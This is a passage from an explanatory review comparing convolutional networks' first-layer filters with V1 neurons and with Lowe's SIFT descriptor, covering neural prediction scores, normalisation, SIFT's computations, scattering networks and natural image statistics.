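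The scores also depend on how the weights w are fitted. Cadena and colleagues added penalties that favoured a few smoothly arranged weights. Without the penalties, the fifth layer's score fell from 52 to 33 per cent, almost as low as the first layer's. Small differences in score between layers or models are therefore weak evidence that one matches V1 better than another.

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, have since shown that predicting V1 responses does not require a deep network. They fitted networks directly to recorded cells and removed parts while the predictions stayed good. On Cadena's macaque recordings, two convolutional layers captured 56 per cent of the explainable variance, and four layers did no better. In mice, with tens of thousands of images and over 14,000 cells, one layer captured 61 per cent, two 71 and four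 73. A single linear filter followed by a nonlinearity captured only 31 per cent in mice and also did badly in macaques. The "fifth layer" result is therefore largely due to VGG's design, which needs several layers of tiny filters to cover an area that one larger filter could cover.

Du and colleagues could cut their first layer to 16 filters with little loss in performance, but the second layer had to stay wide when one network modelled all the cells. The 16 filters were Gabor-like stripes and centre-surround patterns in both mouse and monkey. They look like the filters in networks trained to label photographs, although Du and colleagues trained their networks only to predict neural responses. The usual comparison with V1 is complicated by the model's need for a second stage, after the filters that look like V1 receptive fields, to predict V1 cells well. A filter can therefore resemble a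 cell's receptive-field map without belonging to the same stage of processing as the cell.

Training on natural images does not guarantee good predictions either. *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (2026) tested autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct image patches, on the same macaque data. Their features explained between 19 and 24 per cent of the explainable variance, depending on the training method, which is less than VGG's first layer explained. The work was about training methods and did not try to predict V1 as well as possible, so it is weak evidence of how well autoencoders could do.

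### Colour and orientation

None of the macaque scores above concern colour, because Cadena and colleagues showed greyscale images. Bertoni and colleagues also trained on greyscale images. The case for a resemblance in colour rests on much looser comparisons.

Physiologists distinguish two kinds of colour-opponent cell. A single-opponent cell makes one comparison, such as red minus green, in the same direction across its receptive field. A double-opponent cell makes opposite comparisons in neighbouring regions. For example, a two-pixel filter is double-opponent if its left pixel has weights +1 for red and −1 for green, and its right pixel has −1 and +1. Uniform red light gives 1 − 1 = 0, while red on the left and green on the right gives 1 + 1 = 2. A white pixel beside a black one gives 0, because red and green cancel within each pixel. The filter therefore responds to a border between colours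 but does not respond to uniform colour or changes in brightness. A single-opponent filter, with weights +1 and −1 at both pixels, would give 2 for uniform red and 0 for the red-green border.

In AlexNet's first layer, soft blobs of one colour resemble single-opponent cells, and filters with one colour beside another resemble double-opponent cells. The match is only approximate because the network receives red, green and blue values from a camera, whereas the retina's cones have broad, heavily overlapping sensitivities. "Red minus green" in a photograph is therefore not the difference between two cone signals.

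Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether V1 handles colour and orientation in separate cells. Livingstone and Hubel (1984) reported that colour-selective cells in monkeys cluster in small patches of V1 and mostly lack a preferred orientation, suggesting that V1 has one set of cells for colour and another for form. Johnson, Hawken and Shapley later recorded many macaque cells that respond to both colour and brightness patterns, including double-opponent cells with a preferred orientation. In *Color and orientation are jointly coded and spatially organized in primate primary visual cortex*, Garg and colleagues (2019) imaged thousands of macaque cells and found that a notable share strongly preferred colour to black-and-white patterns and were also selective for orientation.

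The newer evidence favours joint coding of colour and orientation, at least for many cells. This weakens a popular parallel with AlexNet, whose split between stripes on one graphics card and colour on the other resembles the older account of V1 more than the newer one. The parallel was never exact, since a filter with pink on one side and green on the other has an orientation as well as a colour contrast.

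### What a first-layer filter leaves out

Physiologists call the division by neighbouring activity in many V1 models divisive normalisation. A simple version is

R = 100 · a² / (10² + a² + b²)

where a is the output of the cell's own filter and b is the output of a filter with the perpendicular orientation. A grating at the cell's best orientation with a = 10 and b = 0 gives R = 50. Doubling its contrast makes a = 20, and R rises only to 80. If the experimenter instead keeps a at 10 and lays a strong perpendicular grating on top, with b = 20, R falls to about 17. A rectified linear filter would give 10, 20 and 10 in these three cases, because the perpendicular grating has no effect on its weighted sum.

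AlexNet did include this kind of division after its first layer, using the outputs of neighbouring channels at the same position, but most later networks dropped it. Batch normalisation, which often replaced it, differs because after training it rescales each channel by fixed numbers, whatever else is in the image.

Divisive normalisation may be what the Gabor bank lacks. Cadena and colleagues found that VGG's advantage over the bank was unrelated to whether a cell was simple or complex, or to how sharply it was tuned for orientation, so the missing step is probably common to most V1 cells. In 2019 they knew of no work that had learned the full normalisation from responses to natural images. Burg and colleagues built such a model in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021). It predicted macaque cells better than a wavelet model similar to the Gabor bank, though not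 as well as deep networks.

A pattern outside a V1 cell's receptive field may produce no spikes by itself but still weaken or strengthen the cell's response to a pattern inside. An ordinary first-layer unit shows no such effect, because pixels outside its filter do not enter the sum. Bertoni and colleagues added connections between first-layer units, with strengths learned during training. At the same position, units came to support others with a similar orientation and suppress those with a different one. Between positions, the strongest connections tended to join units whose preferred edges would lie along one line or smooth curve. Horizontal connections in V1 also favour cells with similar orientations. The network's connections add activity from other units but do not divide by it, so they reproduce only some of the surround's effects.

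A filter for still images also has no time dimension. Nguyen and colleagues mapped receptive fields at seven delays after an image appeared. In one cell, the map first peaked at 12 milliseconds, changed sign at about 40, and peaked again at 68 with bright and dark regions roughly swapped, so no single picture represents this cell. Cadena and colleagues avoided the problem by counting all spikes between 40 and 100 milliseconds after each image appeared, so their scores don't measure timing.

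Most V1 cells receive signals from both eyes, and the small differences between the two views carry information about depth. *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth* describes a network with units that take input from both eyes and could develop receptive fields of any shape. The study fitted Gabor functions to these fields, partly to find out whether the left-eye and right-eye fields differed in position, phase or both. A filter in a network trained on ordinary photographs cannot have either difference, because it receives one view and learns one set of weights.

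Finally, V1 receives increases and decreases in light through separate ON and OFF pathways, whereas a network receives one signed number per pixel. If that number is x, the ON signal is max(0, x) and the OFF signal is max(0, −x). Their difference is always x, so a cell that gives them equal and opposite weights acts as an ordinary linear filter. But a cell with weights of +1 for ON and −0.5 for OFF gives 4 when x = 4 and −2 when x = −4, which no single weight on x can produce.

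The arrangement of these pathways may also affect which receptive fields a cell can have. Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022) found in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex* that mouse V1 has patches where ON or OFF signals dominate. They could explain the local variety of receptive fields with a model in which each cell adds up a few ON and OFF signals from its neighbourhood. First-layer filters have no such neighbourhoods, because a channel's position in the layer doesn't limit what its filter can learn.

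### Cells that prefer more than an edge

The Gabor model has a more basic problem if a cell responds most strongly to something other than an edge or a set of stripes. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* notes that many V1 cells are neither simple nor complex, and that the classical models often fail to predict how these cells respond to natural images.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, looked for these patterns in mice without assuming what they would be. They showed a mouse 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of V1 cells, then trained a convolutional network overnight to predict the cells' responses. For each cell, they used the network to construct the image predicted to excite it most, and 20 more images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the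 predicted response at 85 per cent or more of the maximum. The next day they showed the images to the same mouse and recorded the same cells.

In a first test on simulated simple cells, the method produced 20 images that all had stripes of the same orientation, width and phase. For simulated complex cells, only the phase varied. Some real cells gave one of these results, but many gave a third, in which one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern while the other part responded to many different pieces of the same texture.

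The predictions largely held in real cells. Across 500 cells in eight mice, the varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, a little below the predicted 85. Ding and colleagues then tested the two-part description by building new images from it, with one region fixed and the other filled with random pieces of a texture. These produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, while images with texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31 per cent. Both parts mattered, but the textured part mattered more. Blanking it in the best image cut the response to 33 per cent, while blanking the fixed part cut it to 74.

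Most of these experiments used cells whose 20 images varied a lot, so they cannot show how common the strongest two-part cells are. But Ding and colleagues got similar results from cells they picked at random among those the network predicted well. The cells formed a continuum in how much their images varied, with simulated simple cells at one end and simulated complex cells at the other.

In most cells the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues suggest that such cells help find the boundaries of objects, where a fine texture often meets a smoother background. When they showed the model cells images made of gratings, 99 per cent responded most to an image with a boundary between two different gratings, whereas most simulated simple cells preferred a single grating. This evidence comes from the model alone, and nobody has shown that mice use the cells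 to separate objects from backgrounds.

Findings from mouse V1 may not hold for monkeys. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found mouse cells that prefer different orientations in different parts of the receptive field, and contrasted them with the Gabor-like fields of primates. Du and colleagues fitted a separate network to each cell and found that mouse cells needed 32 second-layer channels on average, while monkey cells needed only 7. Monkey V1 may be closer to the Gabor model, but the monkey recordings also included far fewer images, and a small data set can make a cell look simpler than it is.

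## What does SIFT compute, and which part of a network does it match?

Lowe designed every step of SIFT by hand, so its formulas can be compared directly with a network's, without curve fitting. One early step, which measures how brightness changes around each pixel, is the closest match to a first-layer filter. The later steps correspond to pooling and normalisation. The steps that set each descriptor's location, scale and orientation have no counterpart in an ordinary convolutional layer.

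### Finding the points

The standard version of SIFT comes from Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. It blurs the image with Gaussians of increasing width σ and takes the difference between neighbouring results:

D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

Here L is the blurred image and k is the ratio between one width and the next. Subtracting one blurred image from another has the same effect as applying a single centre-surround filter, a difference of two Gaussians. Its centre is negative and the surrounding ring is positive, so a dark spot on a bright background gives a large positive value and a bright spot on a dark background gives a large negative one. The value is most extreme when the filter's centre is about as large as the spot, so the search finds the spot's size as well as its position.

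The program compares each value with its 26 neighbours, eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the images for the next smaller and next larger size. It keeps the point, called a keypoint, only if its value is larger than all 26 or smaller than all 26. Lowe used three widths for every doubling of σ. More widths produced more keypoints, but the program was less likely to find the extra ones again after he rotated or shrank the image or added noise to it.

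SIFT's difference-of-Gaussians filter looks like the receptive field of a retinal cell, but Lowe chose it for computational reasons. The program needs the blurred images later anyway, so subtracting one from another takes almost no extra computation. The filter also approximates the scale-normalised Laplacian of a Gaussian, which had given the most stable keypoints in an earlier comparison of several methods.

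Two tests then remove unreliable keypoints. The first removes those with low contrast, where D is between −0.03 and 0.03 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The second removes keypoints on straight edges, since one stretch of an edge looks much like the next and the position along it is uncertain. If D curves by α in its most sharply curved direction and by β in the perpendicular direction, a keypoint survives only if

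(α + β)² / αβ < 12.1

which means that α is less than ten times β. Curvatures of 5 and 1 give 7.2 and pass, while 20 and 1 give 22.05 and fail. In one of Lowe's examples, a picture of 233 by 189 pixels, the search found 832 candidates. The contrast test left 729 and the edge test left 536.

SIFT avoids centring a descriptor on a long straight edge, the pattern that many first-layer filters and simple cells respond to most strongly. Edges still affect the descriptor, because it summarises the whole area around the keypoint.

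### Turning a patch into 128 numbers

SIFT next measures the brightness gradient at each pixel near the keypoint, using the blurred image that best matches the keypoint's size:

g_x = L(x + 1, y) − L(x − 1, y)

g_y = L(x, y + 1) − L(x, y − 1)

The gradient (g_x, g_y) points in the direction brightness rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. SIFT sorts the directions into a histogram of 36 bins, each 10 degrees wide, and gives more weight to steep gradients and to pixels near the keypoint. The highest peak becomes the keypoint's orientation. If another peak is at least 80 per cent as high, SIFT creates a second keypoint at the same place with that peak's orientation. This happens at about 15 per cent of points.

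SIFT measures all later positions and directions relative to the keypoint's orientation. If someone turns the photograph by 30 degrees, that orientation turns with it, so the descriptor stays nearly the same.

The SIFT descriptor uses gradients at 16 by 16 positions around the keypoint. A Gaussian weighting reduces the influence of positions far from the centre, where small errors in alignment matter most. SIFT divides the grid into 4 by 4 squares, each containing 4 by 4 positions, and makes a histogram of gradient directions for each square. Each histogram covers eight directions, 45 degrees apart, so the 16 squares give 128 numbers.

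If the gradient at one position is (0.3, 0.4), its magnitude is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and its angle is 53.1 degrees. The angle lies 18 per cent of the way from the 45-degree bin to the 90-degree bin, so SIFT adds 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 to the first and 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 to the second.

SIFT also shares each gradient between neighbouring squares. If the position is half a step to the right of its square's centre and half a step above it, it lies one eighth of the way to the next square in each direction. Ignoring the Gaussian weighting, the 45-degree bin of its own square receives 0.41 × 0.875 × 0.875, or about 0.31, and the other 0.19 goes to seven other entries. Without this sharing, the descriptor would change abruptly when a small shift moved an edge from one square to the next, or a small turn moved it from one direction bin to another.

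SIFT then divides all 128 numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the vector a length of 1. Doubling the photograph's contrast doubles every gradient, but the division removes this factor. Adding the same brightness to every pixel has no effect either, because the added amount cancels when SIFT subtracts one pixel from another.

Finally, SIFT reduces any entry above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales the list to length 1. Suppose one entry is 0.8 and none of the other 127 exceeds 0.2. The large entry accounts for 0.64 of the squared length, and the others for 0.36. Clipping reduces the squared length to 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and rescaling makes the large entry 0.2/√0.40, or about 0.32. Its share of the squared length falls from 64 to 10 per cent. Lowe added this step because a change in the direction of light can make some gradients on a solid object much steeper while hardly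 changing their directions. He chose 0.2 by experimenting with pictures of the same objects under different lighting.

He also chose the 4 by 4 layout by experiment. In a difficult test, he tilted flat surfaces by 50 degrees, added noise and looked for each keypoint's nearest match among 40,000 others. A single histogram for the whole patch did very badly. Results improved up to 4 by 4 histograms with eight directions, but finer divisions could make matching worse because the descriptor became too sensitive to distortion.

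### SIFT as network layers

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) rebuilt the SIFT descriptor from network layers. They used dense SIFT, which computes descriptors on a regular grid instead of at keypoints, so their construction does not include a keypoint search.

Its first layer has one filter for each of the eight directions. Each is a mixture of two simple filters:

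G_k = cos(45°k) · G_x + sin(45°k) · G_y

G_x has −1, 0, +1 in its middle row and zeros elsewhere. G_y is the same filter rotated 90 degrees. For the gradient (0.3, 0.4), the 45-degree filter gives 0.707 × 0.3 + 0.707 × 0.4 = 0.49.

The next step must turn these outputs into the eight histogram entries. An ordinary rectifier is not selective enough, because a gradient gives a positive output in every direction less than 90 degrees from its own. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore proposed this approximation:

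h_k ≈ max(0, r_k − a‖g‖) / (1 − a),  a = cos 45° ≈ 0.707

where r_k is the output of filter k and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. For the gradient (0.3, 0.4), the exact method, the approximation and a plain rectifier give these values:

| Direction | SIFT's interpolation | Approximation | Plain rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 45° | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 90° | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
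| 135° | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approximation activates the correct two channels, though in slightly different proportions. It is almost a standard network operation, except that the amount it subtracts, a‖g‖, grows with the gradient's magnitude. A network's bias is fixed, so a bias tuned to suppress unwanted directions at low contrast would fail to suppress them at high contrast.

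The remaining steps fit standard layers more easily. Sharing gradients between squares and adding them up is a form of pooling, which a fixed set of filters can carry out. Dividing by the length of the list is a special case of the response normalisation in AlexNet. Clipping needs only a rectifier, because

min(x, 0.2) = 0.2 − max(0, 0.2 − x)

In their experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi used SIFT's exact interpolation instead of the approximation, and the resulting network gave numerically the same output as a standard SIFT program.

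The derivative filters are the part of SIFT that resembles a first-layer filter. Including the earlier blurring makes the resemblance closer, because blurring an image and then subtracting neighbouring pixels is nearly the same as applying the derivative of a Gaussian. This filter has one bright lobe beside one dark lobe, much like a Gabor function with a phase of 90 degrees and a narrow envelope. Derivatives of Gaussians also fit simple cells well.

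However, SIFT's eight filters are far less varied than those in a trained first layer. They are all mixtures of G_x and G_y, so their eight outputs contain only two independent measurements. None has several stripes, unlike many of AlexNet's filters. Mahendran and Vedaldi also note that SIFT's filters are much simpler than learned ones and have many more zero weights.

The complete SIFT descriptor is more like the output of several network operations than the output of one filter. AlexNet's first stage applies filters, rectifies their outputs, normalises them and pools them. SIFT does much the same, but pools before it normalises. Its descriptor is therefore best compared with eight pooled channels read at a 4 by 4 grid of positions.

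Lowe's original account was already close to this description. In *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (1999), he sorted the gradients into eight "orientation planes", each an image containing only gradients near one direction, then blurred each plane and sampled it at fewer points. In network terms, the planes are channels, and blurring followed by sparse sampling is average pooling with a stride. That version also used a second, coarser grid, which brought the descriptor to 160 numbers.

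SIFT's steps for finding a keypoint's size and orientation do not correspond to a convolutional layer. SIFT rotates and scales its sampling grid to suit each keypoint, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same weights at the same angle everywhere. To recognise a pattern at many angles, an ordinary network needs different filters for different angles, or later layers that learn to treat the filters' outputs as equivalent.

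### Colour and other lost information

Standard SIFT discards colour. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), for instance, converts its photographs to greyscale before computing SIFT. A common conversion adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Pure red at (255, 0, 0) and a medium green at (0, 130, 0) both become a grey of about 76, so the greyscale image has no gradient at the border between them. One of AlexNet's red-green filters could respond strongly to the same border. The colour filters on one graphics card, about half of AlexNet's first layer, therefore have no equivalent in SIFT.

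SIFT keeps more information about a greyscale image than a list of histograms might suggest. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this by trying to recover images from their descriptors. They started with random noise and used gradient descent to change its pixels until its descriptors matched those of a chosen photograph. A penalty discouraged extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are unusual in photographs.

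A longer version of the study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), reported an average error of 9.4 per cent for dense SIFT on 100 ImageNet photographs. The error measures the distance between the descriptors of each photograph and its reconstruction, not between the pictures themselves, so the method usually found an image with nearly the same SIFT descriptors as the original.

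They also tested HOG, a related descriptor that puts each gradient entirely into the nearest direction bin. Its error was 36.6 per cent, but fell to 11.6 per cent when they shared gradients between bins, as SIFT does. One likely reason is that gradient descent works poorly when a tiny change in a pixel makes a gradient jump from one bin to another.

Two images can look completely different and have almost the same SIFT descriptors. Tatu and colleagues showed that carefully chosen noise can make the descriptors of nearly any two images match this closely. Mahendran and Vedaldi replied that such noise is very unlikely to occur in natural photographs. Both can be true, because SIFT may preserve most differences between ordinary photographs but miss differences constructed to leave its descriptors almost unchanged.

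### Complex cells and V1 normalisation

Lowe took inspiration from V1's complex cells, which tolerate small shifts, rather than from its simple cells. This tolerance is useful because when a camera moves around a solid object, the edges in the photograph shift by different amounts, and a method that compares gradients position by position soon fails.

Lowe cites experiments by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio, who used computer models of animals and other objects. When they rotated the objects by 20 degrees in depth, recognition accuracy was 35 per cent if gradients were compared position by position, and 94 per cent with simulated complex cells, which allowed the gradients to shift. SIFT's histograms also allow such shifts, since an edge can move several positions and still contribute to the same histogram.

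The 94 per cent is evidence for tolerating small shifts, but the experiment did not include SIFT. Lowe also says that SIFT achieves this tolerance by a different mechanism. SIFT's eight directions cover the full 360 degrees, so an edge that goes from dark to light falls in the bin opposite one that goes from light to dark, whereas the usual model of a complex cell responds equally to both.

*Towards a Computational Model for Object Recognition in IT Cortex* (Lowe, 2000) compares finished SIFT features with cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a much later visual area than V1. These cells can respond to fairly complicated shapes over a wide range of positions and sizes. Lowe based the comparison on shared properties such as tolerance to changes of size, and did not test whether SIFT predicts how the cells fire.

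Muralidharan and Vasconcelos (2010), in *A Biologically Plausible Network for the Computation of Orientation Dominance*, made a more formal connection with V1. They treated how a visual system should decide which orientation dominates at a given place as a statistical problem. An orientation is dominant if its Gabor filter's response is both large and distinct from the responses of other orientations. Their measure is the expected strength of the distinct responses in a neighbourhood. For instance, a response of 10 contributes 9 if it has a 90 per cent chance of being distinct, but only 2 if the chance is 20 per cent.

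They then used known statistics of natural images to show that a standard model of V1 can compute this measure. Their 2010 conference abstract, *On the connections between SIFT and biological vision*, lists the steps as linear filtering, divisive normalisation and levelling off in simple cells, then pooling in complex cells. A perpendicular grating weakened the simulated cells' responses, as it does in V1.

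Muralidharan and Vasconcelos's bioSIFT measure is similar to SIFT's but not identical. They divide responses before pooling, while SIFT pools first and then normalises the whole descriptor. The derivation therefore gives a reason why a method like SIFT should work and should include normalisation, but it does not prove that V1 computes SIFT descriptors.

They also tested the idea on object recognition, using HMAX, a program modelled on the visual cortex. HMAX normally begins with Gabor filters that have no normalisation. Replacing these with bioSIFT units improved its accuracy considerably, which favours normalisation over plain Gabor filters.

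### How AlexNet beat systems based on SIFT

Before 2012, the best systems in the ImageNet contest computed gradient descriptors such as SIFT at many positions in a photograph and combined them into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that describes how those descriptors differ from the ones in a typical collection. A simple classifier then used this vector to label the photograph. These systems learned the classifier and a statistical model of the descriptors from data, but not the descriptors themselves.

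AlexNet had much lower error rates. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested it on the 2010 contest images and entered a version in the 2012 contest:

| Test | AlexNet | Best result with Fisher vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 images, first guess wrong | 37.5% | 45.7% |
| 2010 images, correct label not in the first five guesses | 17.0% | 25.7% |
| 2012 contest, correct label not in the first five guesses | 15.3% | 26.2% |

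AlexNet's 2012 error of 15.3 per cent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs. A single network had an error of about 18 per cent, so its advantage over the rivals was somewhat smaller. The rivals averaged classifiers trained on several types of descriptor, not only SIFT, although summaries often label them "SIFT + FVs".

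These results do not show that AlexNet's first layer was better than SIFT's gradients, because the two systems differed in almost every other way as well. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three other layers, all trained together to reduce errors in the final label. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of the convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1 per cent of the network's weights.

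### Learned layers on fixed filters

A better way to isolate the first layer's contribution is to fix the early filters by hand and train only the later layers. Scattering networks make this possible. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2013) describes them as convolutional networks whose filters come from a formula instead of training.

A scattering network begins with wavelets, which are much like Gabor functions, in several orientations and sizes. Each wavelet ψ has two versions that differ in phase by 90 degrees. The network combines their outputs as in the usual model of a complex cell, but also takes the square root. It then averages the result over a region with a smoothing filter φ:

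S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

where x is the image and ∗ stands for convolution. Bruna and Mallat described these first outputs as similar to SIFT descriptors, since both record how much of each orientation a region contains.

Averaging loses information about how the pattern is arranged. A region with faint stripes throughout can have the same average as one with strong stripes in a few separate patches. The network recovers some of this difference by applying a second set of wavelets before it averages:

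S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

The second wavelet responds to changes in the strength of the stripes, so it gives a larger output for the separate patches.

Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, put trained layers on top of these fixed ones. One of their networks, whose first trained layers used 1 by 1 filters, was about as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNet. Another combined scattering with a ten-layer version of ResNet, a later and more accurate type of network than AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 11.4 per cent of images, about the same as for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet. With small training sets, the combined networks did better than networks that learned every layer.

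These results suggest that most of AlexNet's advantage over SIFT came from its later layers and from training them together, since a network with fixed early filters could match its accuracy. They do not show that SIFT would have worked as well in place of those filters. The scattering network kept information that SIFT discards, because it had a second set of wavelets, used several sizes at once and processed the red, green and blue channels separately.

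### Matching points instead of naming objects

SIFT is used to match points between photographs as well as to recognize objects. In *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014) expected a network trained to name objects to do badly at this matching. Matching points requires small differences, such as those between two patches of fur, that a system for labeling dogs should ignore.

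"Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks: a Comparison to SIFT" compared SIFT with two networks, a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels and a smaller network trained without human labels. The smaller network's training data came from 16,000 patches of photographs, each of which was shifted, rotated, rescaled, recoloured and blurred to make 150 altered versions. The network learned to recognise which original patch each version came from, a task much closer to point matching than naming objects is.

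The same program chose the image regions for every method, so the test compared only the descriptors. Fischer and colleagues altered 16 photographs in six ways at different strengths, which gave 400 pairs of images to match. They also used an older set of 48 real photographs. A match counted as correct if the chosen region and the true one overlapped by at least 60 per cent.

Fischer and colleagues took descriptors from several layers of each network and scaled the patches to different sizes. SIFT did best with patches of 69 by 69 pixels. The networks did best with larger patches, because their filters have a fixed size and their deeper units cover more of the image. The network trained without labels did better in its later layers. For the one trained on ImageNet, the choice of layer hardly mattered once the patch size was right. The main comparison used the fourth layer of both networks.

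Both networks beat SIFT on changes of rotation, size, perspective, lighting and shape, typically by as much as SIFT beat a comparison of raw pixel colours. On blurred images, SIFT did better than the ImageNet network but slightly worse than the network trained without labels. That network had seen blurred patches in training, so the ImageNet network's weakness on blur probably came at least partly from its training images and not only from its design.

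The older photographs gave similar but less clear results. They are a useful check because Fischer and colleagues had chosen patch sizes and layers using the same 400 pairs on which they reported their main results. The networks may also have benefited from colour, which SIFT could not use, but the study did not test greyscale inputs. SIFT was faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per patch on an ordinary processor, compared with 11 for the ImageNet network and 38 for the other network.

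A small change to SIFT challenged this result in the same year. Dong and Soatto (2014), in *Domain-Size Pooling in Local Descriptors*, combined gradient histograms from patches of several sizes around each point, whereas SIFT uses only one size. The new descriptor had no more dimensions than SIFT's and needed no training. They reported that it beat other methods, including some based on convolutional networks, at matching photographs taken from widely separated viewpoints.

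Training can also improve a descriptor without replacing its basic design. Winder and Brown, in *Learning Local Image Descriptors*, treated SIFT as one combination of interchangeable parts and tuned many other combinations on image patches with known matches. The best combinations arranged their histograms in rings and sectors around the point, rather than in a square grid, and used rectified filter outputs. A comparison between SIFT and learned descriptors therefore depends heavily on which parts the researcher lets training change.

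### SIFT in the 2020s

Later comparisons between SIFT and learned descriptors have also depended on the test setup. In *Image Matching across Wide Baselines*, Jin and colleagues (2021) judged methods by how accurately they recovered camera positions. They found that older methods, including SIFT, could still beat some newer learned ones when all the settings were well chosen. The rules for accepting or rejecting matches can affect the result as much as the descriptor does.

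Much of the learning has since moved to those other parts. LightGlue, a 2023 program, uses a trained network to match points between two photographs. It processes all the points together, whereas Lowe's method finds the nearest descriptor to each one. LightGlue usually works with learned descriptors, but its developers also released a version that matches Lowe's 128-number SIFT descriptors.

Some newer systems don't use separate descriptors. VGGT, a transformer published in 2025, takes a set of photographs and directly estimates the camera positions and the shape of the scene. SIFT still contributed to its training, because one of its training datasets, MegaDepth, has camera positions computed by COLMAP, a reconstruction program that uses SIFT by default.

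## Do the statistics of natural images explain the filters?

SIFT, trained networks and simple cells all respond to edges. A popular explanation is that they all process images of natural scenes, which have regular statistics that suit edge-like filters. This explanation works only if it includes statistics of more than two pixels at a time, and even then edge-like filters have a surprisingly small advantage over other filters.

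### Neighbouring pixels and whitening

Nearby pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found a correlation above 0.5 even between pixels 10 apart in standard training images. An image is a sum of waves, and because nearby pixels are similar, the broad waves are strong and the fine ones weak. In natural scenes, a wave's amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is its spatial frequency. Its power is the square of its amplitude, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter.

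Whitening removes these correlations. It splits the image into uncorrelated components, such as waves, and divides each one by its standard deviation, which strengthens fine detail relative to broad patterns.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the procedure. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Their scaled sum and difference are

s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,  d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

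The sum s and the difference d are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Whitening divides each by its standard deviation, which multiplies s by 0.75 and d by 2.24. This triples the size of the difference relative to the sum.

A difference between neighbours is a crude edge detector, so whitening might seem to explain edge filters already. It does not, because many other pairs of filters whiten these two pixels equally well. Call the whitened outputs p and q, and rotate them by an angle θ:

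p′ = p cos θ + q sin θ

q′ = −p sin θ + q cos θ

Both new outputs have variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. They are as white as before, but the filters have changed. At 45 degrees, apart from a change of sign in the second, they are

1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂ and 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁

Each filter now takes one pixel and subtracts half of its neighbour, which is a two-pixel version of a centre-surround pattern.

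The same freedom exists with any number of pixels. If C is the table of covariances between pixels and the rows of W are whitening filters, then WCWᵀ = I, the identity matrix. For any rotation R,

(RW)C(RW)ᵀ = R(WCWᵀ)Rᵀ = RRᵀ = I

A rotation of the 144 outputs from a 12 by 12 patch has 10,296 free angles, and whiteness does not determine any of them.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared two standard ways to choose the filter matrix W. Principal component analysis requires the filters to be at right angles, and gives waves that cover the whole patch when applied to natural images. Symmetric whitening requires W to equal its own transpose, and gives identical centre-surround filters with centres one pixel wide. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, also tried a random rotation, which gave patterns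 with no regular structure except a preference for a band of spatial frequencies. None of these methods gives filters like those of V1 simple cells.

### What pairs of pixels miss

The first few principal components of natural image patches look oriented, but this isn't evidence of edges. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field found that the principal components looked the same for noise images with random phases but the same amplitude at each frequency as natural scenes.

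A sharp edge is a sum of waves whose phases line up at one place. Pairwise correlations depend on how strong each wave is but not on where its crests fall, so they are the same for an edge and for noise made of waves with the same strengths.

*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), a second paper from that year, demonstrated the problem with a picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field generated a new picture that matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and it had no oriented lines. When they instead matched the statistics of 3 by 3 blocks, the lines came back. The blocks cover a much smaller area, but their statistics describe how up to nine pixels vary together.

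### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field proposed that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one patch. They modelled a patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active coefficients, where λ sets the weight of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. They tried log(1 + a²), |a| and −exp(−a²) for S, with similar results.

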